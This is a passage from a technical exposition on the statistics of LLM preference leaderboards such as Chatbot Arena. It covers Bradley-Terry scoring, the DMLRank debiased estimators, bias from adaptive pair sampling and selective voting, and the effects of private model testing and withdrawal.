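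They find that five of the rankings together cover over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Rankings with extreme scores can easily meet this condition. Five random orderings would each put the winner above the loser half the time, so at least one would do so for 31 votes in 32, or 97%.

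A more convincing test would fit a ranking to half of the votes in each language, use it to predict the other half, and repeat this with random groups of votes of the same size for comparison. The study makes it plausible that preferences vary by language, but without such a test it doesn't show by how much.

### Different users, identical votes

Two populations of users can disagree in different ways and still produce the same pairwise vote shares. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues construct an example with six models, A to F. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, there are ten equal groups with different rankings, but everyone ranks F fourth and A, B or C first. For any two models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes earlier in the alphabet.

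If an arena collects only one vote from each user, its data can't distinguish these populations, and the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from A to F in both cases. The model also fits poorly, predicting that A beats B 53% of the time and F 66% of the time, when both actual rates are 60%. An analyst with enough votes would notice the misfit but still wouldn't know which population had produced it.

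The difference matters to someone who picks a model by trying the top three. In the second population, these always include the user's favourite, but in the first, they are the three models that 40% of users like least. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask for local stability. A list of the top *k* models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to all *k* models on the list. The top three fail this test in the first population because 40% of users, more than one third, prefer F to all three.

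They also propose a procedure that produces approximately stable rankings, and show in experiments based on LMArena data that the Bradley-Terry ranking can violate stability. Their guarantee is loose. For a list of *k* models, the dissatisfied share is at most about 16/*k*, which is trivially true for lists of 16 or fewer. They report much better results in practice. The larger obstacle for an arena is that the procedure needs roughly *k* comparisons or more from each user. The public data that Moondra and colleagues used don't identify which votes came from the same person.

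### Scores without the Bradley-Terry model

If the model may be wrong, one option is to decide first what a score should mean and then estimate exactly that. This is the idea behind DMLRank, a method from *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. (DML stands for debiased machine learning.) Let $\mu_{ij}(x)$ be the probability that a user prefers model *i* to model *j* on prompt *x*. A score is any smooth function *F* of these probabilities, averaged over prompts:

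$$\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[F(\mu(X))\big]$$

Dennis Frauen and three colleagues, who developed the method, focus on three choices of *F*. The Borda score is a model's average win rate against all others. The Bradley-Terry projection converts each win probability into log-odds, then uses least squares to find the strengths whose differences best fit those log-odds, weighting all pairs equally. Each model's strength is then its average log-odds against all models, with zero for the comparison with itself. Rank centrality is the random-walk score of the spectral method, computed here from the win probabilities.

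In the triangle where A beats C with log-odds of 0.6 and the other pairs are even, the three scores are as follows.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 57.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | +35 points | 0 | −35 points |
| Rank centrality | 34.7% | 34.0% | 31.4% |

All three scores rank A first, but rank centrality puts it barely ahead of B. The scores measure different things, so none of them is the correct one, and the people who run a leaderboard have to choose which to use.

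DMLRank applies *F* to each prompt before averaging, so its Bradley-Terry projection differs from Arena's target even for two models. If A beats B 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest, averaging the log-odds gives a gap of 191 points, while pooling the votes gives a win rate of 70%, or 147 points. The projection therefore gives more weight to overwhelming wins on some prompts than Arena's target does. The Borda score is 70% whether the win rates are averaged across prompts or the votes are pooled.

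By default, DMLRank counts an ordinary tie as half a win for each model. Where users can say that both answers were good or both were bad, DMLRank counts "both good" as a win for both models and "both bad" as a loss for both.

### Correcting a machine-learning prediction

Prompts rarely recur, so nobody can measure $\mu_{ij}(x)$ directly. DMLRank trains a predictor $\hat\mu$ on the votes, which estimates the win probability of every pair on every prompt. Averaging $F(\hat\mu(x))$ over the prompts gives a first estimate, called the plug-in estimate. It inherits all the predictor's errors, so DMLRank adds the one-step correction from efficiency theory. With one battle per prompt, two possible outcomes and no effect of the answers' order, the estimator is

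$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[F(\hat\mu(x_t))+\frac{J_{i_tj_t}(\hat\mu(x_t))}{\hat\pi_{i_tj_t}(x_t)}\,\big(y_t-\hat\mu_{i_tj_t}(x_t)\big)\right]$$

The last factor is the result minus its prediction. *J* is the derivative of the score with respect to that pair's win probability, so a pair with no effect on the score contributes nothing. Dividing by the pair's sampling probability makes up for the battles the arena didn't show. As in Li and colleagues' method for low-rank tables, the predictor must be fitted to different votes from those used in the correction.

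If the predictor wrongly gives every pair in the triangle a 50% win probability, the plug-in estimate of A's Borda score is 50%. The score's derivative with respect to A's win probability against C is 0.5, because A has two opponents, and 5% of all battles are between A and C. Each win for A over C therefore contributes a correction of 0.5/0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, and each loss contributes −5. A wins 64.6% of these battles, so the correction averaged over all battles is 0.073. The corrected score is 57.3%, which is A's true Borda score.

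This happens because the Borda score is linear in the win probabilities. If the arena supplies the true sampling probabilities, the corrected estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of votes, however bad the predictor is. Arena's statement about its own scores would be true of the corrected estimate, as long as every pair of models has some chance of being sampled and, given the prompt, the choice of pair doesn't depend on how the user would vote.

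For nonlinear scores such as the Bradley-Terry projection, some bias remains that depends on the square of the predictor's error. The proof of normality requires the predictor's error to fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is about 7 percentage points for 33,000 votes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are a particular problem because log-odds diverge there.

Estimates are also less precise without the Bradley-Terry assumption. If all models in the triangle are equally strong and prompts make no difference, the efficiency bound for the projected gap between A and B is 24 points for 1,000 votes, the same as for the weighted Bradley-Terry fit. The plain fit's 11 points depend on assuming the Bradley-Terry model is true. Weighting therefore wastes information if that assumption holds, but an analyst who wants the uniform target without making it can't do better than the weighted fit.

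### How well does DMLRank work?

Frauen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated votes for three models, with wins, losses and ties. They ran each setting 100 times and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores.

| Score | Estimate | Coverage, 1,000 prompts | Coverage, 2,000 prompts | Coverage, 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | plug-in | 17% | 20% | 15% |
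| Borda | corrected | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | plug-in | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Bradley-Terry projection | corrected | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | plug-in | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | corrected | 91% | 95% | 95% |

The plug-in intervals are useless because they don't account for the predictor's errors. The correction fixes them almost completely for the Borda score and rank centrality, and it cuts the estimation error at 3,000 prompts by half or more for all three scores. Coverage for the Bradley-Terry projection is still only 85%, which is clearly too low, since chance alone moves coverage by about four percentage points either way with 100 runs. The curvature of the log-odds is a likely cause.

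In another simulation with four AI models, Frauen and colleagues added cycles of increasing strength to votes that otherwise followed the Bradley-Terry model. Without cycles, the most accurate estimator was the version that assumes Bradley-Terry, as efficiency theory predicts. Once the votes included cycles, the projection was more accurate because it doesn't make that assumption. The researchers also gave the predictor the opinions of simulated AI judges as an extra input. More accurate judges led to more accurate scores, and the correction protects the estimate from a bad judge.

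They then applied the method to 32,980 early Chatbot Arena prompts with 20 models, describing each prompt by its vocabulary and estimated toxicity. All three scores gave rankings close to the published one, though the Bradley-Terry projection deviated the most. The plug-in intervals again shrank to almost nothing. The exercise shows that the method runs on real votes and that the choice of score can change some ranks, but it can't show which ranking is better because nobody knows the models' true scores.

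### What happens to pairs that never meet?

The simulations made the method's task easier by giving every pair at least a 5% chance of being compared on each prompt. With 427 models, the average pair has a chance of one in 90,951, and the correction divides each vote's residual by its pair's chance. This does no harm if pairs are sampled evenly. With 100 votes on every pair, for example, the standard error of a model's average win rate would be a quarter of a percentage point. But a few votes can dominate a score if some pairs are much rarer than others. Frauen and colleagues suggest trimming or clipping the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some bias.

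DMLRank can't estimate a score that depends on a pair of models with a sampling probability of zero. No vote provides any information about that pair's win probability, and the correction would divide by zero. A predictor could still fill in a number based on how the two models did against others, but there would never be any votes to correct it. DMLRank can't add up gaps along a path of shared opponents, because it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair also needs a nonzero sampling probability on every kind of prompt. If two models meet only on coding prompts, those votes can't be used to determine how they would compare on poetry.

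An arena could still use the method if it scored models only against those they can currently meet, for example by each model's average win rate against all public models in service. It could compute this win rate without the Bradley-Terry model and keep the estimate unbiased by recording the sampling probabilities. But the scores would change whenever the set of models in service changed, and the leaderboard could no longer rank a model from 2026 against one that Arena had retired before the newer model's release.

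## What if pairs are chosen by past votes or by the models' strengths?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the arena draws every battle independently, with sampling probabilities that never change. Real arenas adjust these probabilities. They may give new models extra battles, pair models with similar scores or favour the current leaders. The last two rules depend on earlier votes, which statisticians call adaptive sampling. The Bradley-Terry fit still works under adaptive sampling, but the usual argument for its standard errors no longer holds.

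### Why the fit survives

Let $\pi_t(i,j)$ be the probability that the arena picks models *i* and *j* for battle *t*, given the record of all earlier battles. The probability of the whole record is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\;\underbrace{\pi_t(i_t,j_t)}_{\text{the pair, given the past}}\times\underbrace{p_t^{\,y_t}(1-p_t)^{1-y_t}}_{\text{the vote, given the pair}}$$

The strengths do affect which pairs appear, but only through the earlier votes. We can calculate the first factor from the record and the arena's rule without knowing the strengths, so it drops out when we differentiate, and the equations for the strengths stay the same. *A note on the statistical view of matrix completion* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about filling in incomplete tables. Estimation is valid if the entries are missing at random, meaning that the pattern of missing entries depends only on the observed data.

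If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the equations also remain correct on average, because the result minus its expectation, $y_t-p_t$, still averages zero given the past and the chosen pair. A running sum of such terms is a martingale, and much of the theory of independent votes also applies to martingales. If the model doesn't hold, the plain fit's target depends on the schedule, and therefore on the early votes that shaped it.

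### What adaptive sampling breaks

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and the arena gives them a second battle only if A wins the first. They then fight 1.5 battles on average, and A wins 0.75 of them, or half. But A's win rate is 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages only 37.5%. The average is below 50% because a second battle can offset a first win but never a first loss.

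The same bias appears with more votes, for example when the two models meet 100 times and the arena adds 300 battles only if A is ahead. If A is behind, the estimated gap stays on average 28 points too low. If A is ahead, the extra votes shrink the error, and the estimate is on average 7 points too high. Overall, the estimate is about 10 points too low. The usual 95% interval happens to keep its coverage in this example. Coverage falls to 91% under another natural rule, where the arena adds the 300 battles whenever the interval from the first 100 includes zero, which leaves the order unclear.

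Collecting a hundred times as many votes at each stage wouldn't help. The bias and the standard error would both fall to a tenth, so coverage under the second rule would still be 91%. The total information about the gap depends on luck in both cases, since the arena collects either 100 or 400 votes, and this variation doesn't average out as the numbers grow.

Repeatedly checking the results causes a related problem. An analyst who compares two equal models at ten evenly spaced times, and stops as soon as a 95% interval for their difference in strength excludes zero, will declare one of them better 19% of the time. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) points out that leaderboard methods generally assume a fixed number of evaluations and don't protect against this. Anytime-valid intervals protect against it because they are wide enough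 to hold at all times simultaneously.

Adaptive sampling also undermines the random folds in one-step estimators, because the votes used for the correction are no longer independent of those used to fit the table of strengths. If A and B get a second battle only when A wins the first, a second vote in one fold shows that A won the first vote in another. An estimator that gives more weight to rare pairs would then weight A's losses more heavily than its wins, and the correction would no longer average zero. Splitting the votes by date avoids this if the analyst corrects each fold with a table fitted only to earlier votes, but the earliest votes then can't contribute to the correction.

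### When are the intervals still valid?

Instead of independence, the central limit theorem for martingales requires that no single vote dominate the sum and that the ratio of the accumulated information to some nonrandom, growing amount approach one. LMSYS applied this theorem in 2024 to its estimator of win probabilities, which divides each result by the probability of sampling its pair. The estimator meets the first condition if every pair's sampling probability stays above some positive number, and the second if the probabilities converge.

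Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a similar result for weighted Bradley-Terry scores. Their theorem keeps the number of models fixed while the number of votes grows, and it requires that

- the sampling probabilities for each kind of prompt converge,
- every pair keeps at least some minimum probability,
- the arena picks the pair without knowing more about the coming vote than the prompt and the past record reveal, and
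- no model beats another with certainty.

The estimator weights each vote by $1/\pi_t$, where $\pi_t$ is the pair's probability at the time the arena drew it, so the arena has to log these probabilities. If all four conditions hold, the weighted scores are asymptotically normal, with the same variance as if the arena had used the final probabilities from the start. This is true even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The intervals are then valid for the scores that a uniform schedule would give.

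Convergence can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose an arena gives most battles to the five models with the highest current scores. If the fifth and sixth models are equally strong, which of them is in the top five keeps changing by chance, so the sampling probabilities never converge.

Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's sampling probability falls to zero as battles accumulate, no regular estimator of its win probability has an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where *n* is the total number of battles. For example, if the probability in battle *t* is $1/\sqrt t$, the pair gets only about 2,000 votes in a million battles. The estimate still improves, but halving its standard error takes sixteen times as many battles instead of four.

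They tested their theory on simulated votes for ten models. The prompts and answers were real, but a reward model, an AI system that rates answers, replaced the users. Each of the 1,000 trials had 10,000 battles, and the arena drew a tenth of them uniformly at random. The table gives the lowest coverage among the nominal 90% intervals for the 45 gaps between models.

| How the simulated arena chose the other battles | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
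|---|---|---|
| Only among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% |
| In inverse proportion to the estimated gap | 50% | 87% |
| By Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| With triple weight for models in the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

Coverage of 88% is about what is to be expected as the lowest among 45 correct intervals over 1,000 trials, so the weighted fit passes the test. The unweighted fit fails whenever the schedule is far from uniform. However, the simulated votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the test treats only the scores under uniform sampling as true, so the unweighted intervals are centred on different scores. This alone could explain the failures. The experiment doesn't show how an unweighted fit would do under adaptive sampling if the votes did follow the model.

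It also has far fewer pairs than a real arena. If Arena drew a tenth of its battles uniformly at random, each of the 90,951 pairs on its text board would have about ten such votes out of more than nine million. Any two of five favoured leaders would be about 80,000 times as likely to meet as most other pairs. The theorem would still apply in the limit, but the weights would make the scores extremely noisy.

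### How much does an arena gain by choosing pairs?

Chatbot Arena's active sampling rule of 2024 picked the pair whose interval would shrink most with another vote more often than the rest. LMSYS gives the probability of sampling pair *a* as

$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}}{n_a+1}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_{t,aa}$ the estimated variance of a single observation. For a given variance, a pair with twice as many votes as another is about 2.8 times less likely to come up, so the rule mostly evens out the vote counts. In the version that Sargent and colleagues simulated, the variance is the Fisher information $p(1-p)$, and the vote counts end up proportional to its fifth root. An even match then gets only 25% more votes than a 400-point mismatch. This explains why the unweighted fit did well under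 this rule in their simulation.

LMSYS compared the adaptive rule with random sampling on votes simulated from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating all the pairs' win probabilities to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random sampling. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random sampling, only 5% fewer. The rule is designed to estimate each pair separately, but the scores are estimated from all pairs' votes together, so the gap between two models' scores may already be precise even if the pair has few votes of its own.

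Arena's current policy is simpler. It samples public models about equally often, with some adjustments. The last row of the table is based on a version of the policy that Arena described in 2025. With triple weight for models in the top 30%, two of those models are paired nine times as often as two of the others.

Newer designs choose pairs to improve the score estimates directly. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside two consumer apps and had 501,003 comparisons of 49 models by July 2025. A new model first battles the model in the middle of the ranking several times. If it wins most of these battles, it next meets the middle model of the upper half, and otherwise the middle model of the lower half. This continues until the new model is evenly matched or fewer than three models remain, which takes about five rounds for 49 models.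 A model can land in the wrong half by chance. With 50 battles per round, for example, this would happen about 15% of the time to a model that is 50 points stronger than its opponent. Later votes can still correct its score, because the Bradley-Terry fit uses all battles.

After placement, the arena mostly pairs models whose scores differ by less than a threshold, and it favours pairs with few votes. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with scores spread over 1,000 points and found that a threshold of about 150 points recovered the scores best. In a related calculation, matching by score reduced the total variance of the scores by 37% with 10,000 battles and by 32% with a million, so uniform sampling would need 59% and 46% more votes to be equally precise. These gains are much larger than the 5% that LMSYS reports, partly because uniform sampling wastes many votes on lopsided battles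 when scores are spread so widely.

A fixed threshold takes no account of how well the comparison graph already connects two models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose pairs by their effect on the whole Fisher information matrix, which for the Bradley-Terry model is the graph Laplacian. They use two standard criteria. A-optimality minimises the total variance of the estimates, and D-optimality maximises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the joint confidence region for all strengths. For a Laplacian, leaving out the direction that shifts all strengths equally, one extra vote between *i* and *j* multiplies the determinant by

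$$1+p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two models. The best next battle is thus informative in itself and joins two models that the existing votes connect poorly. In the earlier chain of four equal models with 400 votes per link, a vote between the two ends raises the determinant by 0.75%, and a vote between neighbours raises it by 0.25%. If the ends are 400 points apart, in three equal steps, the first figure falls to 0.29% and the second stays the same. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient than existing ones on simulated and real data.

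DMLRank, the method for scores that don't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, comes with its own sampling policy. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* derives the probabilities that minimise the total variance of the scores for a given budget. For binary votes, each pair's probability is proportional to

$$\frac{|J_{ij}|\,\sqrt{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}{\sqrt{c_{ij}}}$$

within fixed limits, where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of a vote and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly the pair's win probability affects the scores. For Borda scores, the average win rates, $J_{ij}$ is the same for all pairs. At equal cost, an even match then comes up 1.7 times as often as a 400-point mismatch. For the Bradley-Terry projection the ratio is reversed, and the mismatch comes up 1.7 times as often. The projection averages the log-odds of all pairs without assuming that they add up along a path, so each pair needs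 its own votes, and lopsided pairs have the noisiest log-odds. Whether an arena should seek out close matches or mismatches therefore depends on whether the analyst trusts the Bradley-Terry model.

In a simulation with about 2,000 votes, this policy reduced the squared error by 8% for Borda scores, 4% for the projection and 15% for rank centrality. The uncertainty across the 50 runs was larger than these differences, so they could be due to chance.

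Adaptive sampling seems to help most when it targets one specific question. Sargent and colleagues simulated an arena designed to identify the best of ten models from 10,000 votes. They assigned 90% of the battles to pairs in which at least one model might still be the best. This certified the correct winner in 52% of trials, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. Using an AI judge's predictions, corrected with the human votes, raised the figure to 74%.

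### Direct battles or a chain?

To see how close the matches should be, suppose the gap between two models is 4 units, or 695 points, so that the stronger one wins 98% of their battles. For a gap *g*, the variance from a single vote is $2+e^{g}+e^{-g}$, which is one divided by the Fisher information. With *n* direct votes, the variance of the estimated gap is therefore 57/*n*.

The arena could instead place other models at equal distances between the two and let only neighbours meet. A chain of *k* links has *n*/*k* votes and a gap of *g*/*k* on each link, and the errors of the links add up. The total variance is

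$$\frac{k^2}{n}\left(2+e^{g/k}+e^{-g/k}\right)$$

| Models in between | Gap on each link | Variance | Standard error with 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 695 points | 57/*n* | 13.1 points |
| 1 | 347 points | 38/*n* | 10.7 points |
| 2 | 232 points | 55/*n* | 12.8 points |
| 3 | 174 points | 81/*n* | 15.7 points |

Using one model in the middle is best. Each vote then gives six times as much information as a direct one, which more than makes up for splitting the votes between two links and adding the links' errors. Splitting every link again less than doubles the information per vote, which is too little to make up for the extra links. For gaps below 578 points, direct battles are better than a chain through one midpoint.

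The best threshold that Wang and colleagues found reflects this trade-off. If the threshold is too high, the arena uses votes on matches whose outcome is nearly certain, and if it is too low, only long chains of comparisons connect models that are far apart in strength. Their optimum is lower than the steps in the table suggest because their criteria cover all models at once, and most of the gaps that matter for the ranking are small. A real leaderboard also has many parallel chains between any two models.

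### Strict matching destroys overlap

The calculation assumes that differences in strength add up along the chain. Votes from close matches alone can't test this for models that are far apart. If models are spread evenly over 1,000 points and only those within 150 points of each other are ever paired, 72% of pairs have a sampling probability of zero. Neither inverse-probability weighting nor DMLRank can make up for their missing votes, because both need overlap, which means that every pair has a real chance of meeting.

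Strict matching can split the models into groups that are never paired with each other. With a 150-point threshold, a new model 160 points above all others would have no permitted opponent. Inclusion Arena's rule prevents this by pairing a model with the nearest ones if too few are within the threshold. But if a group of strong models is more than 150 points ahead of the rest and large enough to supply its own opponents, the rule never pairs its members with the weaker models. The relative position of the two groups then depends on other battles, such as placement matches or those sampled at random in the arena's first two weeks.

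Overlap also requires that the probabilities aren't too close to zero. Li and colleagues assume, for the inverse-probability-weighted version of their low-rank estimator, that every combination of task and pair has a probability between two fixed multiples of the uniform probability. The remaining error in their theorem grows with the ratio of the larger multiple to the smaller. That ratio would be about 80,000 in an arena that reserves 90% of its battles for five leaders out of 427 models.

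Maintaining overlap costs money because the arena must run expensive models in battles it would otherwise avoid. Sargent and colleagues show that an AI judge can lower this cost by making the estimates more precise, so that the arena can choose a smaller share of battles at random. In a simulation with four models priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, a judge that predicted every true win probability exactly cut the cost by 53% without loss of precision. A judge whose predictions were equal parts truth and error saved 14%, and an uninformative one saved almost nothing. Even a very good judge can't replace all human votes while individual preferences are noisy.

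### When the pairing itself is informative

If an arena pairs models by their current scores, the pairings depend only on recorded votes, so they add no information about the models' strengths beyond what is in the record. But if the arena knows more than the votes show, for instance from private tests of a model before its release, and pairs models by their true strength, the list of battles itself contains information about the strengths. Whether an analyst can use that information depends on what they know about the pairing rule.

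If the sampling probabilities could be anything, the pairings give no information about the strengths, because every pattern of pairings is compatible with every set of strengths. Li and colleagues treat the sampling distribution as an unrestricted nuisance, so their efficiency bound, which counts only the information in the votes, still holds if the arena matches models by true strength. The plain fit also remains correct, because the expected result of a vote, given its pair, is unchanged.

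If the analyst knows the formula that links strength to pairing, the bound is lower. Suppose a new model X can be paired with either of two older models, whose strengths are known to be 0 and 1. The arena chooses the stronger one with probability $\sigma(2(\theta_X-0.5))$, where σ is the logistic function. If X is halfway between them, each pairing carries information of 1 about X's strength and each vote carries 0.235, so the list of X's opponents is more than four times as informative as the votes.

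But using this information is risky. If the formula has 0.7 where the analyst assumes 0.5, the combined estimate is about 28 points too low, and more votes don't reduce the error. The estimate would also depend mostly on the arena's private tests, although the leaderboard is meant to report what users prefer. Ignoring the pairings makes the estimate less precise but avoids both problems.

A different kind of informative pairing occurs in Inclusion Arena, which sometimes shows three answers and asks the user to pick one. Wang and colleagues count this as two comparisons, each between the winner and one of the losers. Whether a pair enters the data therefore depends on the vote, and strong models appear more often. If users pick each model with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, the Bradley-Terry fit still approaches the correct strengths. However, the two comparisons share a winner,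 so they aren't independent. Standard errors calculated as if they were independent are 18% too small when the three models are equally strong.

### Which efficiency results still hold?

Neither of the two main efficiency theorems of 2026 covers adaptive sampling. Li and colleagues assume that pairs and tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* makes the same assumption for prompts, pairs and votes. Both methods split the votes into random folds.

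Duan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness*, relax independence for low-rank tables in a different way. One of their examples is the assignment of baseball umpires to games. An umpire can officiate only one game a day, so the assignments within a day depend on each other. Duan and colleagues treat each day's assignments as a sequence of draws without replacement, which gives them a martingale. They still assume that the days are independent and that every permitted set of assignments is equally likely, so their theory doesn't apply to an arena that uses today's votes to choose tomorrow's pairs. Also, each of their observations measures one cell of the table, whereas a vote compares two.

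The theorem by Sargent and colleagues covers adaptive sampling, but only for a fixed number of models and without low-rank structure. Its optimality is also of a different kind, since their estimator has the smallest total variance only within a class of weighted estimators. For a plain board with a fixed number of models, the martingale argument gives a stronger result. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the sampling probabilities converge to a schedule that connects all models, maximum likelihood has the same large-sample variance as under independent draws from that schedule. None of these results covers a low-rank table that grows while earlier votes determine the next pairs.

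An arena can avoid the problem by working in batches. It could fix its sampling probabilities for a month, use the results to set the next month's, and correct each month's estimates with a table fitted only to earlier months. Given the earlier votes, the votes within a month are then independent draws from a fixed distribution, as the efficiency theorems require.

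## What if models and votes enter the data for reasons that nobody records?

An arena can log the probability with which it draws each pair of models, and an analyst can then adjust for how the arena chose the pairs. But visitors also choose whether to vote, and AI companies choose which of their models to release, for reasons that nobody records. These choices can distort the scores even if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the arena draws all pairs equally often.

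### Votes that depend on the preference

Visitors can't choose which models they see, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that they may keep chatting before they vote. They can also leave without voting. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, meet 2,000 times, and 1,000 visitors prefer each. If 60% of the visitors who prefer A vote, but only 50% of those who prefer B do, the arena records 600 votes for A and 500 for B. The fit puts A ahead by ln(600/500) = 0.18 units, or 32 points. More votes would narrow the interval around 32 points but wouldn't remove this error.

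In general, let *q* be the share of visitors who prefer A, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the chances that a visitor who prefers A or B actually votes. The log-odds in the recorded votes are then

$$\ln\frac{q\,r_A}{(1-q)\,r_B}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln\frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

The last term is the error. It vanishes if the two groups vote equally often, so low turnout alone does not cause it. It arises only when selection depends on the outcome, meaning that among battles between the same two models in the same recorded context, such as the prompt's language and category, the chance that a vote enters the data still depends on which answer the visitor prefers.

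Inverse-probability weighting can't remove this error because it gives every A–B vote the same weight, whichever model won, so the ratio stays at 600 to 500. The correct weights would be 1/0.6 for a vote for A and 1/0.5 for a vote for B, but the arena can't find them without knowing which model the 900 visitors who left preferred. A's true share is 30% if all 900 preferred B and 75% if they all preferred A. Without further assumptions, the gap could be anything from −147 to +191 points.

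Testing how well the Bradley-Terry model fits wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the chance of voting, $r_i$, depends only on which model $i$ the visitor prefers, the recorded votes follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with $\theta_i+\ln r_i$ in place of each strength $\theta_i$. A model whose admirers vote more often therefore looks stronger. Even small differences in voting rates can matter at the top of a board. If visitors who preferred one of two equal models were 4% more likely to vote than those who preferred the other, that model would appear to lead by seven points.

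If turnout differs for a reason the arena records, such as the length of the answers, an analyst can group the votes by that reason and weight each vote by the inverse of its group's turnout. This works if, within each group, turnout doesn't depend on which answer visitors prefer. To check this, an arena could urge a random sample of visitors to vote and compare their votes with those of visitors who vote without being urged.

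### Battles inside ordinary chats

On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it creates inside ordinary one-model chats. These battles carry over the earlier turns of the chat, and their prompts are longer and harder than usual and more often involve coding and instruction following. Arena reports that the extra votes noticeably narrow the confidence intervals. But because these votes come from different situations, they can also change the quantity being estimated.

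Visitors can skip the vote in these new battles, and Arena drops the skips, so every counted vote is for one of the two models. In an ordinary battle, a tie counts as half a win for each model. Suppose 48% of visitors prefer A, 32% prefer B, and 20% see no difference. If the undecided visitors vote for a tie, A's win rate is 58% and the rating gap is 56 points. If they skip, A's win rate is 60% and the gap is 70 points. The same opinions produce a larger gap in the new battles.

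To correct the new votes' two biases, towards the answer on the left and towards the company whose model answered earlier in the chat, Arena adds features to its regression. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the general method, in which such features enter beside the models and one logistic regression estimates all the coefficients together. For the two biases, the regression could take the form

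$$\ln\frac{P(\text{left wins})}{P(\text{right wins})}=\theta_L-\theta_R+\gamma\,d+\delta\,(s_L-s_R)$$

where *d* is 1 for a battle inside a chat and 0 otherwise, and $s_L$ and $s_R$ show whether each model comes from the same company as the earlier answers. The coefficients γ and δ absorb the two biases.

The left-hand bias is easier to deal with. If the site places the two models at random, each benefits equally often, and the bias only makes large gaps look slightly smaller. For example, a bias of 50 points would make a gap of 174 points look about 3 points smaller.

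The company bias doesn't cancel, because visitors choose some companies' models far more often than others. Suppose the advantage is 35 points, and a popular company's model gets this advantage in 40% of its battles inside chats, while a small company's model gets it in 5%. Without a correction, these battles would overstate the popular company's lead by about 12 points. A single coefficient removes this error only if the advantage is the same for every company. If it were 50 points for the popular company and 20 for the small one, a common correction of 35 points would leave an error of about 7 points.

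A separate coefficient for each company would allow for such differences, but it would also change whose opinions count. People who chat with a company's models probably like them, and the coefficient would adjust for that preference as if it were bias. Within the new battles, the comparison of that company's models with others would then depend on visitors who had chosen to chat with other companies' models.

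Correction terms like these suffice if the arena records the relevant feature for every vote, the feature varies within pairs, and its effect on the log-odds is the same for all pairs. Once the features are known, whether someone votes must also not depend on which answer they prefer. The change in prompts doesn't meet the third condition, because harder prompts help some models and hurt others. If A leads B by 20 points on ordinary prompts and by 60 points on long ones, raising the share of long prompts from zero to a quarter moves A's lead from 20 to about 30 points. Neither of Arena's two terms can correct for that shift. An analyst would need separate scores for each kind of prompt, or weights that keep the mix of prompts constant.

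### Private tests and withdrawal

The models on a leaderboard are a selection too. Arena allows a company to test several variants of an unreleased model at once, each under its own anonymous label. A test lasts until the variant's rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws the variant. Arena then gives the company the results privately and removes the variant from the site. If the company later releases the model, Arena can publish a score that includes the test votes, but marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

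Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models. If each of the others included one private variant, public models would give 60% of the answers that visitors compare.

The option to withhold a model biases published scores even if a company tests only one variant. After 1,000 votes in even matches against opponents whose scores are already precise, a model's score has a standard error of 11 points. Suppose the company releases the model only if this preliminary score exceeds its true strength. Half of such models then reach the board, and their preliminary scores are 9 points too high on average. The estimation method works correctly for every model, and the bias arises because only the overestimates are published.

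### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The main evidence on how companies used these options comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the board. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers up to April 2025. Because private variants don't appear in Arena's released data, they also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it.

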